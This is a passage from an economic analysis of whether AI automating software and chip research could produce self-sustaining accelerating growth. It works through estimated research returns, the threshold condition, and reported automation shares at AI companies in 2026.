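| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and compute | about 1 |

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of whose work to count. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research, and OpenAI's researchers draw on ideas from universities. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out this outside work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate. For example, if the wider research community grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the quick estimate would rise from 1.3 to 1.9. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the big companies may be less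 useful because they often fail at the scale of the largest models.

The estimate depends just as much on how progress is measured. The size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run its models, but Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates for AI use the cost of training them. Nobody knows whether returns are similar for training and running models. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running language models of equal performance halved every 3.6 months. Putting that rate into the quick estimate would give returns of 2.7, though some of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency, which would give returns of 1.6.

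Measuring progress by intelligence instead of efficiency could move the estimate either way. A modest rise in intelligence might be worth a great many extra researchers, which would make returns higher. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so the same research would yield less measured output.

Better training data also complicates these estimates. If most past progress came from data, historical returns may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve by redesigning algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce data for later stages of training, such as practice tasks with answers a computer can check. A large role for data would therefore weaken the case for high returns but not rule them out.

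Finally, every estimate relies on an idea production function that economists developed for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, the research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is far outside those conditions. A historical r of 1.2 is therefore weaker evidence than such a measurement would usually be.

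### Counting hardware's contribution twice

The most serious problem for the two-loop question is that software and computing power grew together. More compute let researchers run more experiments, and some of the resulting progress would not have happened with a fixed stock of chips. A forecaster who measures software returns by headcount alone and then adds chip returns counts the benefit of better hardware twice.

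An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose software efficiency and headcount each double 1.1 times a year, experiment compute doubles twice a year, and research depends equally on people and compute.

| What the estimate covers | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount as the only input | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Headcount and experiment compute | 1.1 / 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Labour's half of that return | 0.71 × 0.5 | 0.35 |

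The estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.71 because research inputs historically grew faster than headcount. It falls further, to 0.35, for a future in which AI multiplies the labour while experiment compute stays fixed, because only half of the research input then grows. The lower figure assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute.

The hypothetical growth rate for compute is realistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which is two doublings a year, and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures include the cost of serving customers. They also measure spending, so computation has grown faster than they show if chips have become cheaper to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products.

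Ho and Whitfill's figures give a similar result. With compute at two-thirds of research spending, labour accounts for only a third of the measured return. Their OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to about 0.32, and their paper-based estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. The top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. The paper-based estimates may need a larger cut, because this one assumes that the number of papers measures all research input. If it mainly reflects the number of researchers, the original estimates also leave out the growth of compute.

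Hardware can also inflate measured progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains to a company with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains to one with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once there isn't enough compute to benefit from them.

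This bias may be smaller in future. Existing algorithms may suit large scales because researchers expected to have ever more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other kinds of improvement, but nobody has tested how many they would have found.

### What to add to chip returns

Taking only labour's part of the software return would be too pessimistic if chips are improving too, since better chips also allow more experiments. In the invented example, half of the software return of 0.71 responds to AI labour, which grows with both software and chips. The other half responds to experiment compute, which grows with chips alone if spending stays the same:

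g_S = 0.355 × (g_S + g_H) + 0.355 × g_H

Chip quality follows the same rule as before, with b for the returns to fully automated chip research:

g_H = b × (g_S + g_H)

The two equations imply that growth speeds up if b is above about 0.48. Simply adding b to the headcount figure of 1.0 would make almost any positive b seem enough. Adding it to 0.35 instead would make it seem that b must be above 0.65, because that sum leaves out how better chips speed up experiments.

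With Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures in place of the invented ones, chip returns would need to exceed about 0.42 for the two loops together to pass the threshold. On a fixed stock of chips, the software loop's return would be 0.32, far below the threshold, yet the loop would need only modest help from chip research. This result depends on the uncertain estimate of 0.96 for the return on staff and compute together. If the true return were 0.6, with the same weights, chip returns would need to exceed about 0.57.

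## Estimates of the returns to chip research

If some of the software estimates above are right, chip returns of only 0.4 to 0.6 would take the two loops together past the threshold. Published estimates of chip returns start at about 5, meaning that chip quality doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative research. That figure covers everything research budgets pay for, including equipment, but AI would supply only the cognitive labor.

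### Moore's law

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much research different technologies need to keep improving at a steady pace. It found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The returns to chip research depend on how much chips improved as well as on how much research effort grew. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by 4 gives returns of about 5. The continuous growth rates, 35% a year for transistors and 6.8% for research effort, give 5.1.

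With λ = 1, β is then about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density reduces the growth rate a given team can achieve by about 13%. Ideas got harder to find, but slowly compared with the improvement in chips. Twenty-one doublings are a roughly two-million-fold gain. If computation per dollar had risen that much, the same spending on chips could have run about two million times as many AI researchers, while an 18-fold increase in researchers was enough to keep density growing at the same rate.

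The estimated returns depend on which research is counted. The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* converts the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers into the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents gives research growth of 4.8% a year and returns of 7.3. A broader count gives growth of 7.6% a year and returns of 4.6.

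Counting Intel's R&D alone gives growth of 13.6% and returns of only 2.6. However, Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's estimated R&D in 1971, and much of that growth reflects its expansion from a very small firm to a very large one. Intel also built on other firms' research, which grew more slowly.

### Computation per dollar

Transistor counts are an imperfect measure for this purpose, because the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computation a dollar buys. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) therefore compares growth in computation per dollar with growth in cumulative R&D spending. Davidson took the spending data from Bloom and colleagues and extended them past 2015 using recent trends. The last row covers GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

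| Period | r | Growth in computation per dollar | Growth in cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 (whole period) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses 5.2 as a median estimate. At that value, if cumulative research grew by 17% a year, computation per dollar would grow by 88% and double about every nine months. The recent doubling time is about two and a half years.

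Davidson's estimate of 5.2 closely matches the 5.1 from transistor counts, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Both estimates rely on much the same record of research spending, so an error in that record would affect both.

Other measures of chip progress give similar results when combined with the same 5.4% growth in research. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, which implies returns of 6.4. Specialisation, such as hardware that works with less precise numbers, added a further gain of up to tenfold. Designers can't repeat that gain many times, because calculations need some minimum precision, so a forecast should probably leave it out.

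The most recent chip generations in these sources point to slightly lower returns. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) finds that progress slowed across three successive NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100. At its estimate of the current pace, hardware would still become about 38 times more cost-effective over 15 years, or 24% a year, which implies returns of 4.5. This is close to Davidson's figure, even though the essay argues that transformative AI is very unlikely to come soon. The estimate is based on prices, which are imperfect evidence of costs because they also reflect demand, discounts and competition. If NVIDIA's profit margins rose over this period, the technology improved faster than the prices suggest.

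### The lower figure implied by GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. It adds no new measurement, but its parameters imply a much lower return on spending.

Epoch AI starts with a λ of 0.4, an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, and divides it by 5.2 to get a β of 0.077. It then assumes that 1% more research spending buys about 0.35% more research labour, so it multiplies λ by 0.35. This lowers λ to 0.14 and the return on spending to 1.8.

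That reduction doesn't seem to belong in an estimate of the hardware loop. Davidson's figure compares chip progress with money spent, so any difficulty in turning money into labour has already lowered it. The loop also supplies AI labour directly instead of hiring it in a tight market. The 1.8 is therefore weak evidence that chip returns are low.

The λ of 0.4 matters more for speed. With full automation and returns of 5.2, each doubling of chip quality would take 0.57 times as long as the last if λ were 1, but 0.80 times as long if λ were 0.4. A chess program is a poor guide to how well chip researchers work in parallel, so the pace of a hardware explosion is much less certain than the historical ratio used to estimate its returns.

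### From research spending to AI labour

Forethought started from Davidson's figure and adjusted it in steps to estimate the strength of the hardware loop.

| Adjustment | r after it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (all research inputs) | about 5 | Historical data on chips and R&D |
| Count only cognitive labour | about 3 | Assumed 60% share of inputs |
| Better chips also allow more capable models | about 6 | Davidson's estimate of the gains from training compute |
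| Easy gains run out | about 4 | Rough judgement |
| Current chip designs approach their limits | lower, no figure given | Expert opinion |

The first reduction to the estimate accounts for equipment and materials, which R&D budgets pay for along with people. AI can increase cognitive labour without increasing these other inputs. If cognitive labour makes up 60% of research inputs, doubling it raises research effort by 0.6 doublings, and the estimated returns fall from 5.2 to 3.1.

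Forethought gives no data for the 60%, but the conclusion that hardware alone passes the threshold does not depend much on the exact share. If the share were one-third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply for AI software, returns would be 1.7. They would fall below 1 only if the share were under 19%. This calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing equipment, but the need for physical experiments could limit progress more than this assumption allows.

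The figure rises from 3 to 6 because it is multiplied by σ, the weight of 2 from the adding rule. The evidence for this step concerns AI training, not the history of chips. If better chips only allowed more copies of the same AI, the figure would stay at 3, and the later cut for easy gains would lower it to 2 instead of 4.

Forethought next lowers its estimate from 6 to 4 to account for returns falling as researchers use up the easier improvements. Davidson's data offer some support for this, since returns fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. But the starting figure of 5 comes mainly from the years after 2008, so it already includes much of that decline, and the reduction has to represent a further fall before AI takes over chip research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found no sign that chip improvements had been getting harder to find at an increasing rate, so cutting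 the estimate by a third may be too cautious.

Forethought lowers its estimate a final time to account for experts who think that current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. It doesn't say by how much, but still considers returns likely to be "comfortably above 1". The estimate before this reduction is 4, so it would have to fall by more than 75% to drop below the threshold of 1.

Davidson also warns in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons of the 2023 research, that hardware progress might become much harder as chips approach physical limits. The *Takeoff speeds report* allows for this by reducing r near those limits, but adds that a new approach to computing could make progress faster.

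The rounded figures may seem more precise than they are. Forethought's 65% estimate for the hardware loop alone leaves a 35% chance that it would fall short of the threshold, which is a large allowance for error around a central figure of 4 or a little less.

### The case for a much lower figure

The historical figure is based on the assumption that research alone made computation cheaper. Davidson adopts this as a deliberate simplification, but chip firms also spend heavily on factories and machines. By the report's figures, the industry spent about $70 billion a year on R&D and $130 billion on capital. Much of the capital spending only let firms make more chips, but some of it paid for the equipment needed to make better ones.

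As a deliberately harsh assumption, suppose a dollar of capital spending contributed as much to chip quality as a dollar of R&D, and both kinds of spending grew at the same rate. R&D would then be 35% of the inputs, and cognitive labour, at 60% of R&D, would be 21%. Multiplying 5.2 by 0.21 gives returns of 1.1.

If capital spending had instead grown by 10% a year while R&D grew by 5.4%, returns would fall to 0.7. Davidson's figures for TSMC show that such a gap is possible for a while. Its capital spending was on course to grow by about 35% a year between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4% to 5% for its research spending. The gap was probably smaller over a longer period, since the whole industry's revenue grew by only about 6% a year from 2012 to 2020.

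These results are probably too low, because they are calculated as if a factory that makes more of the same chips made each chip better. They also leave out the benefit of more capable models. Using Forethought's value for this benefit would double the two results to 2.2 and 1.4.

Production experience may also explain some of the past gains. As a factory makes more of a chip, its staff learn to waste less material and produce fewer faulty units. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also predicts that costs will fall as production lines mature. If half of the growth in computation per dollar came from experience, the returns to research would be 2.6 instead of 5.2. AI researchers could not reproduce that half through research alone, because it depends on making more chips.

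Research outside the chip industry may also lead to overestimates of r. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gives the example of a materials science advance that leads to a better chip. Bloom and colleagues did not need to correct for this, because outside help makes chip research look more productive and they were trying to show that its productivity had fallen. It matters more when estimating r, because the estimate then includes gains from research missing from the spending data. AI would have to do some of that outside research too, or wait for others to do it.

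According to the same working paper, the estimates could also be too low. If the data miss some of the R&D from the early years, research effort grew more slowly than the data show, and returns were higher than 5.

### Are returns already much lower?

Chip progress has slowed since the early decades of Moore's law, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds data on the price of computation consistent with a slowdown. The most pessimistic figure comes from a semiconductor executive quoted in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, who put Moore's law at a doubling every five years, compared with a tenfold gain every five years in the past. A doubling every five years is growth of about 14% a year, which would imply returns of 2.6 if research grows at 5.4% a year.

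Research on AI chips may also have grown faster than the industry average. NVIDIA's R&D spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU computation per dollar by that rate gives returns of 2.0. Using the executive's pace of progress instead of the 28% would lower returns to about 1.

That combination is a poor central estimate, though it is useful as a stress test. NVIDIA's budget also pays for software and other products, and its chips benefit from the research of manufacturers such as TSMC, whose spending grew far more slowly. The executive was describing Moore's law in general, while AI chips have improved through better design as well as smaller transistors.

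Davidson acknowledges that it is uncertain which research to count. Research aimed at AI chips is probably more relevant over the next few years, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI. Over longer periods, progress may depend on materials science and entirely new kinds of computing, which would make the relevant research budget much larger. An estimate based on the whole semiconductor industry is a compromise between these narrow and broad definitions.

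### What it would take to fall below 1

A figure of 5 must be cut by more than 80% to fall below 1. None of the adjustments above does this alone at its central value, but together they might. Suppose cognitive labour is 60% of research inputs, returns fall by a third as easy gains run out, and half of past progress came from capital spending and production experience. Then:

5.2 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 1.04

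Even a small further cut for physical limits would put the hardware loop below the threshold. The calculation assumes that better chips only let companies run more copies of the same AI. If better chips also allow more capable models, with σ at 2, the result is about 2.1, and the cut for physical limits would have to remove more than half of that to put the loop below the threshold.

The hardware loop could therefore fall below the threshold, but only if several pessimistic assumptions all hold. On the central estimates, chip research passes the threshold without help from software once AI does all of it. There is only a fairly narrow range of chip returns in which each loop falls short alone but the two together pass. With Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures for software, that range is about 0.42 to 1, which is between 80% and about 92% below the figure of 5.

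Partial automation is a more likely reason for the hardware loop to fall short of the threshold. If returns to chip research are 4 but AI performs only a fifth of the research tasks, the loop contributes 0.8 to the sum, which is below the threshold without a contribution from software.

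## How much automation of each field crosses the threshold

The two loops can sustain acceleration while humans still do some of the research on software and chips. Each loop contributes its returns multiplied by the share of its research that AI does, so a field with high returns can contribute a lot even when humans do most of the work. On the central estimates, the chip loop alone would pass the threshold once AI did about a fifth of chip research, while the software loop alone would need almost complete automation.

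### If AI does all the research

Assuming full automation, Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance of sustained acceleration from software alone, 65% from chip research alone and 75% from the two together. If the two loops were independent, the chance that neither would cross the threshold alone would be 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%, leaving an 82.5% chance that at least one would. The combined chance should be higher still, because two loops that each fall short alone can cross the threshold together. The 75% estimate is therefore consistent with the other two only if the returns to software and chip research are correlated.

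The obstacle Forethought expects to weaken both loops at once is that extra intelligence might not help much with research, perhaps because human researchers in many fields are already near limits that thinking can't remove.

A 25% chance of such a shared obstacle is enough to explain the 75%. Suppose the obstacle is that extra intelligence barely helps with research, so both loops fail when it is present. To keep the overall probabilities at 50% and 65%, software must pass 67% of the time when the obstacle is absent, and chips 87% of the time. If the loops are otherwise independent, at least one passes on its own in about 72% of all cases. The total reaches 75% if the loops pass only in combination in another 3% of cases.

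These figures leave little probability for the case in which neither loop crosses the threshold alone but the two together do. Chip research alone accounts for 65 of the 75 percentage points, so at most 10 remain for this case. Someone who thinks chip returns are probably low should give it more weight. Forethought notes that correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible.

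### The condition for partial automation

In their 2026 working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put numbers on the condition for explosive growth when AI does only part of the work:

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

The first two terms represent the software loop, with a return of 1, and the hardware loop, with a return of 5. The other two cover the rest of the economy, where f_A is the automated share of general research, such as work on medicines or materials, and f_Y is the automated share of the production of ordinary goods and services.

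The table gives the share of tasks AI would have to perform to cross the threshold if it automated every field in the row equally and no others. The middle column uses the working paper's returns. The last column replaces the 5 with 3, which is what remains if cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research.

| Fields that AI automates | Share needed, chip returns of 5 | Share needed, chip returns of 3 |
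|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 100% | about 100% |
| Chip research | 20% | 33% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 25% |
| All four sectors | 13% | 18% |

Automating as little as 20% of chip research can be enough because chips have improved so much for each increase in research. Suppose AI does 20% of chip research and the AI workforce doubles. Research effort then rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. At returns of 5, chip quality grows with the fifth power of cumulative research, so 15% more cumulative research doubles it (1.15^5 ≈ 2). The better chips double the AI workforce again, and the cycle repeats.

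Automating an equal share of software research lowers the required share of chip research only from 20% to 17%, because one percentage point of chip research counts as much as five of software research. Whether software can pass the threshold alone depends heavily on its returns. At returns of 1.2, AI would need to do 83% of software research, and at returns below 1, even full automation would not be enough.

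Growth would accelerate only slowly if automation passed the threshold by a small margin. If AI did a quarter of chip research, with returns of 5 and λ = 1, each doubling of chip quality would take about 97% as long as the one before. Starting from the recent doubling time of two and a half years, chip quality would take more than 70 years to reach infinity in the equations, and chips would hit physical limits long before that. With full automation and the same starting pace, it would take about six years. The thresholds in the table mark where growth stops slowing down, and a fast takeoff requires shares well above them.

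### Reinvested output and general research

The f_Y term describes a feedback loop through spending on chips. AI does some of the work of producing goods and services, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. If AI did all of this work, doubling the AI workforce would double output. If a constant share of output went to chips, chip purchases would double too, which is why the term's coefficient is 1.

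General research contributes less directly. A better medicine or a cheaper alloy makes the economy more productive, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Even fully automating general research would contribute only 0.53, about half the threshold, so it could not sustain acceleration alone.

Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop and also assume that computing hardware grows in step with the output that pays for it. They point out that the loop can operate inside a single company. An AI company with better models earns more and can buy more chips without driving up their price much. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. But investors have paid for most of the spending so far, so the growth in chip purchases is weak evidence that AI's own output is sustaining the loop.

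For the economy as a whole, f_Y still seems small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey doesn't measure the share of tasks AI performs, but a large share would be hard to reconcile with such small effects.

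Automating a small share of the wider economy barely changes how much chip research AI must do to cross the threshold. If AI does 26% of software research, 5% of general research and 2% of other production, the last two add less than 0.05 to the sum and lower the required share of chip research from about 15% to 14%. They would matter much more if AI spread quickly through ordinary work. If AI did 40% of other production (f_Y = 0.4), the required share of chip research would be below 7%.

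### Two loops that each fall short

Leaving out the wider economy, the adding rule gives the share of chip research that AI must do for any given level of software automation:

f_H = (1 − f_S r_S) / r_H

Suppose AI does all software research but software returns are only 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Software progress would slow down if the stock of chips were fixed. To reach the threshold, the hardware loop has to contribute the remaining 0.2, which requires AI to do 4% of chip research if hardware returns are 5, or 20% if they are 1. In either case, the hardware loop would not reach the threshold alone.

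The table shows the share of chip research needed when AI does all software research.

| Software returns | Chip returns 0.4 | Chip returns 1 | Chip returns 3 | Chip returns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no share suffices | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 | any share above zero | any share above zero | any share above zero | any share above zero |

These are break-even shares, so AI would have to do more than the share shown for growth to speed up. In the bottom row, software alone is exactly at the threshold, so any contribution from chips pushes the total above it.

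Only one cell rules out acceleration even with full automation. Its software returns of 0.5 and chip returns of 0.4 sum to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Chip returns of 0.4 would be less than a tenth of the historical figure, so this outcome requires most of the pessimistic adjustments to chip returns to hold at once. Low automation could much more easily keep the sum below 1. With software returns of 0.5 and chip returns of 3, full automation gives a sum of 3.5, but the sum is only 0.8 if AI does all the software research and a tenth of the chip research.

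The sum therefore depends heavily on how much of each field's research AI does. Suppose software returns are 0.8 and chip returns are 3. If AI does 90% of software research and 5% of chip research, the sum is 0.87. If it does 40% of software research and 25% of chip research, the sum is 1.07, even though AI does much less of the work that AI companies do themselves.

### How much software research AI did in 2026

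Anthropic has published the most specific figures. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

The results vary greatly with the figure used as the automation share. The table uses an assumed value of 1 for software returns and includes a 50% row for comparison.

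| AI's share of software research | Chip share needed, chip returns of 1 | Chip returns of 3 | Chip returns of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

If AI does 26% of software research, the software loop contributes 0.26, and the chip loop must contribute the other 0.74 to reach the threshold of 1. With chip returns of 5, AI would need to do about 15% of chip research.

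The rise from 1% to 26% took five months, so any estimate of the software share may soon be out of date. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and tentatively conclude that AI could handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Other leading companies give less precise accounts. OpenAI said that it used AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google said that almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas involved AI to some degree, but both statements could be true whether AI did 5% of the research or 50%.

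### Why a share of the work is not the model's f

The f in the condition measures how much research effort rises when AI labour rises. Doubling AI labour raises research effort by 20% if f is 0.26 and by 74% if f is 0.8. None of the companies has reported how much more research it would get from doubling its AI labour.

Spending would be a better guide to f than a count of tasks, for the same reason that some estimates of software returns weight each input by its share of the research budget. If a company spends $900 million a year on human researchers and $100 million on running AI researchers, its f for research labour would be about 0.1, even if the AI wrote 80% of the code. OpenAI's spending on running AI researchers has grown very quickly, but the company has not published its share of the total. A company that is still learning how to use its AI researchers may spend less on them than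 they are worth, which would make f higher than their share of the budget.

Writing code is also only part of building a leading model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides that work into research and engineering, with engineering including writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. If writing code accounted for 40% of the value of all this work, and AI did none of the rest, an 80% share of code would amount to automating 32% of the work by value.

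AI also does some research work other than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also report that recent models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still could not complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. A research project that depends on fixing such a bug still has to wait for a person, no matter how much of the code AI wrote.

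The amount of code engineers produce may overstate their gain in productivity. The number of lines that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the company's engineers estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions even the fourfold figure. In an earlier discussion, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value.

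The essay *My picture of the present in AI* says that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody has a good understanding of how it fits into the larger system. These problems matter less in AI research than elsewhere, since researchers usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects.

AI also changes which work gets done, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out. Suppose a team used to run 10 experiments a week and now runs 40, with AI handling 30 that nobody would have bothered to run before. AI does 75% of the experiments, but if those 30 are worth only as much as two of the original ones, the team's output has risen by just 20%. The 26% figure could overstate AI's contribution in the same way if AI's share of the work includes many low-priority tasks. It could also understate the contribution, because it leaves out AI's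 help with the other 74%.

### From a productivity gain to a gap that chips could fill

Researchers can estimate the strength of the software loop from productivity gains without knowing f. Cunningham and colleagues compared the productivity gain from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 9%, with the 15% they estimate a self-sustaining software loop would need. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

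The 15% figure comes from the index rising about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. With software returns of 1, each doubling of software efficiency must double research effort to keep growth steady, so a 4.5-point rise must double research effort. That is about 15% more effort per point, compounded continuously.

The 9% per point comes from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, spread over 16 points of progress. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by 48%, or 0.56 doublings. The software loop therefore contributes about 0.56 to the sum, and chips would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1.

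The fourfold figure is probably too high. It also describes only people's tasks, but research needs compute as well as labour. The table shows how the result changes when these two problems are taken into account.

| Assumption about the reported speed-up | Gain per index point | Software's contribution | Chip share needed, returns of 3 | Chip share needed, returns of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort rose fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 15% | 9% |
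| Research effort rose twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 24% | 14% |
| Labour rose fourfold but is a third of research input | 3% | 0.19 | 27% | 16% |

The last row probably sets the required share for chips too high, because it ignores the extra experiments that better chips make possible. Even so, the required share varies less than the software estimate. Software's contribution falls by two-thirds from the top row to the bottom, while the required share at chip returns of 5 rises only from 9% to 16%.

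The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise as models improve, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the speed-up had reached only twofold after the first 12 of the 16 points and then doubled to fourfold over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

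Another of their calculations suggests a weaker loop. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI researchers accounted for a tenth of all research spending, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For each point to raise it by 15%, AI researchers would have to account for at least half of the budget and perhaps all of it. The 15% to 30% range is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models. It also includes only the benefit of better AI researchers, not of running more of them.

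### What faster AI progress would mean

Measuring directly how fast AI models improve would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a company found that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

That would be stronger evidence than engineers' opinions of their own productivity, but it wouldn't show that software is above the threshold. A loop below the threshold still multiplies growth that comes from outside it, so a combined contribution of 0.5 would double the growth rate while companies keep buying chips. That calculation assumes progress has settled at its new pace. If progress is still speeding up as AI takes on more tasks, the doubling could be an early stage of a larger acceleration. A second doubling, without faster growth in chip purchases or another jump in the automation share, would be much better evidence of a loop above the threshold.

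Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research guessed that about fivefold would be enough, where fivefold uplift is equivalent to every researcher working five times as fast. If the relationship is a simple power law, a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate.

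Faster progress might also be limited to certain kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an algorithm against a clear measure of success, from broad capabilities that are useful across the economy. The software loop could run on narrow capabilities for a while, because much software research consists of tasks a computer can check. Chip research includes many such tasks too, but it also requires physical experiments and practical knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Software's automation share could therefore rise rapidly while the chip share remains much lower.

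### How much chip research AI does

No public source gives a figure for chips comparable to Anthropic's 26%. Chan and colleagues note that AI already aids chip design, citing AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind coding agent, found a simpler equivalent for part of a circuit in Google's AI hardware. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design more fully.

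These examples show that AI can do useful chip research, but they cover a small part of the field. If arranging blocks made up 2% of all chip research and AI did all of it, the hardware loop would contribute 0.1 at returns of 5. AI would have to do a wider range of work to reach 15%. If design made up 40% of chip research, for instance, AI could reach 15% by doing 40% of design work, without doing any manufacturing research. But the historical returns of 5 reflect advances in manufacturing as well as design, so returns might be a good deal lower if AI improved only the designs.

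The history of chip design is a check on these low thresholds. For decades, engineers have used computers to design chips, and better chips have made the design software more powerful. If computers had long done a fifth of chip research in the model's sense, and returns were 5, progress should have sped up without any growth in research spending. Instead, it slowed even though spending grew. So either the computers' share was well below a fifth, or returns were lower than 5.

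The estimated returns to chip research would be lower if computers had already been doing a modest share of it. Between 2006 and 2022, GPU computation per dollar grew by 28% a year and research spending by 5.4%, which gives returns of 5.2. If computers had done a tenth of that research, and their output per dollar had also risen by 28% a year, research effort would have grown 2.8 percentage points faster, at 8.2% a year, and returns would have been 3.4. With 26% of software research automated and software returns of 1, crossing the threshold would then require automating about 22% of chip research instead of 15%, including whatever conventional design software already does.

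## When experiments, human tasks or serial work limit research

The adding rule assumes that each doubling of AI labour raises research effort by the same proportion. If AI does a fifth of chip research, the first doubling raises research effort by about 15%, and so does the tenth. After ten doublings, there is about a thousand times as much AI labour but the same number of people. Progress might slow well before then. People may not be able to do their part of the work any faster, companies may not be able to run enough experiments, and some steps have to wait for others to finish.

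### Tasks that only people can do

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a simple example of the first problem. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ (theta), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If θ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of people, for instance by testing thousands of hypotheses without selecting them carefully. If θ is below 1, the shortage of people eventually limits the work, however fast the computers are. The adding rule assumes θ is exactly 1.

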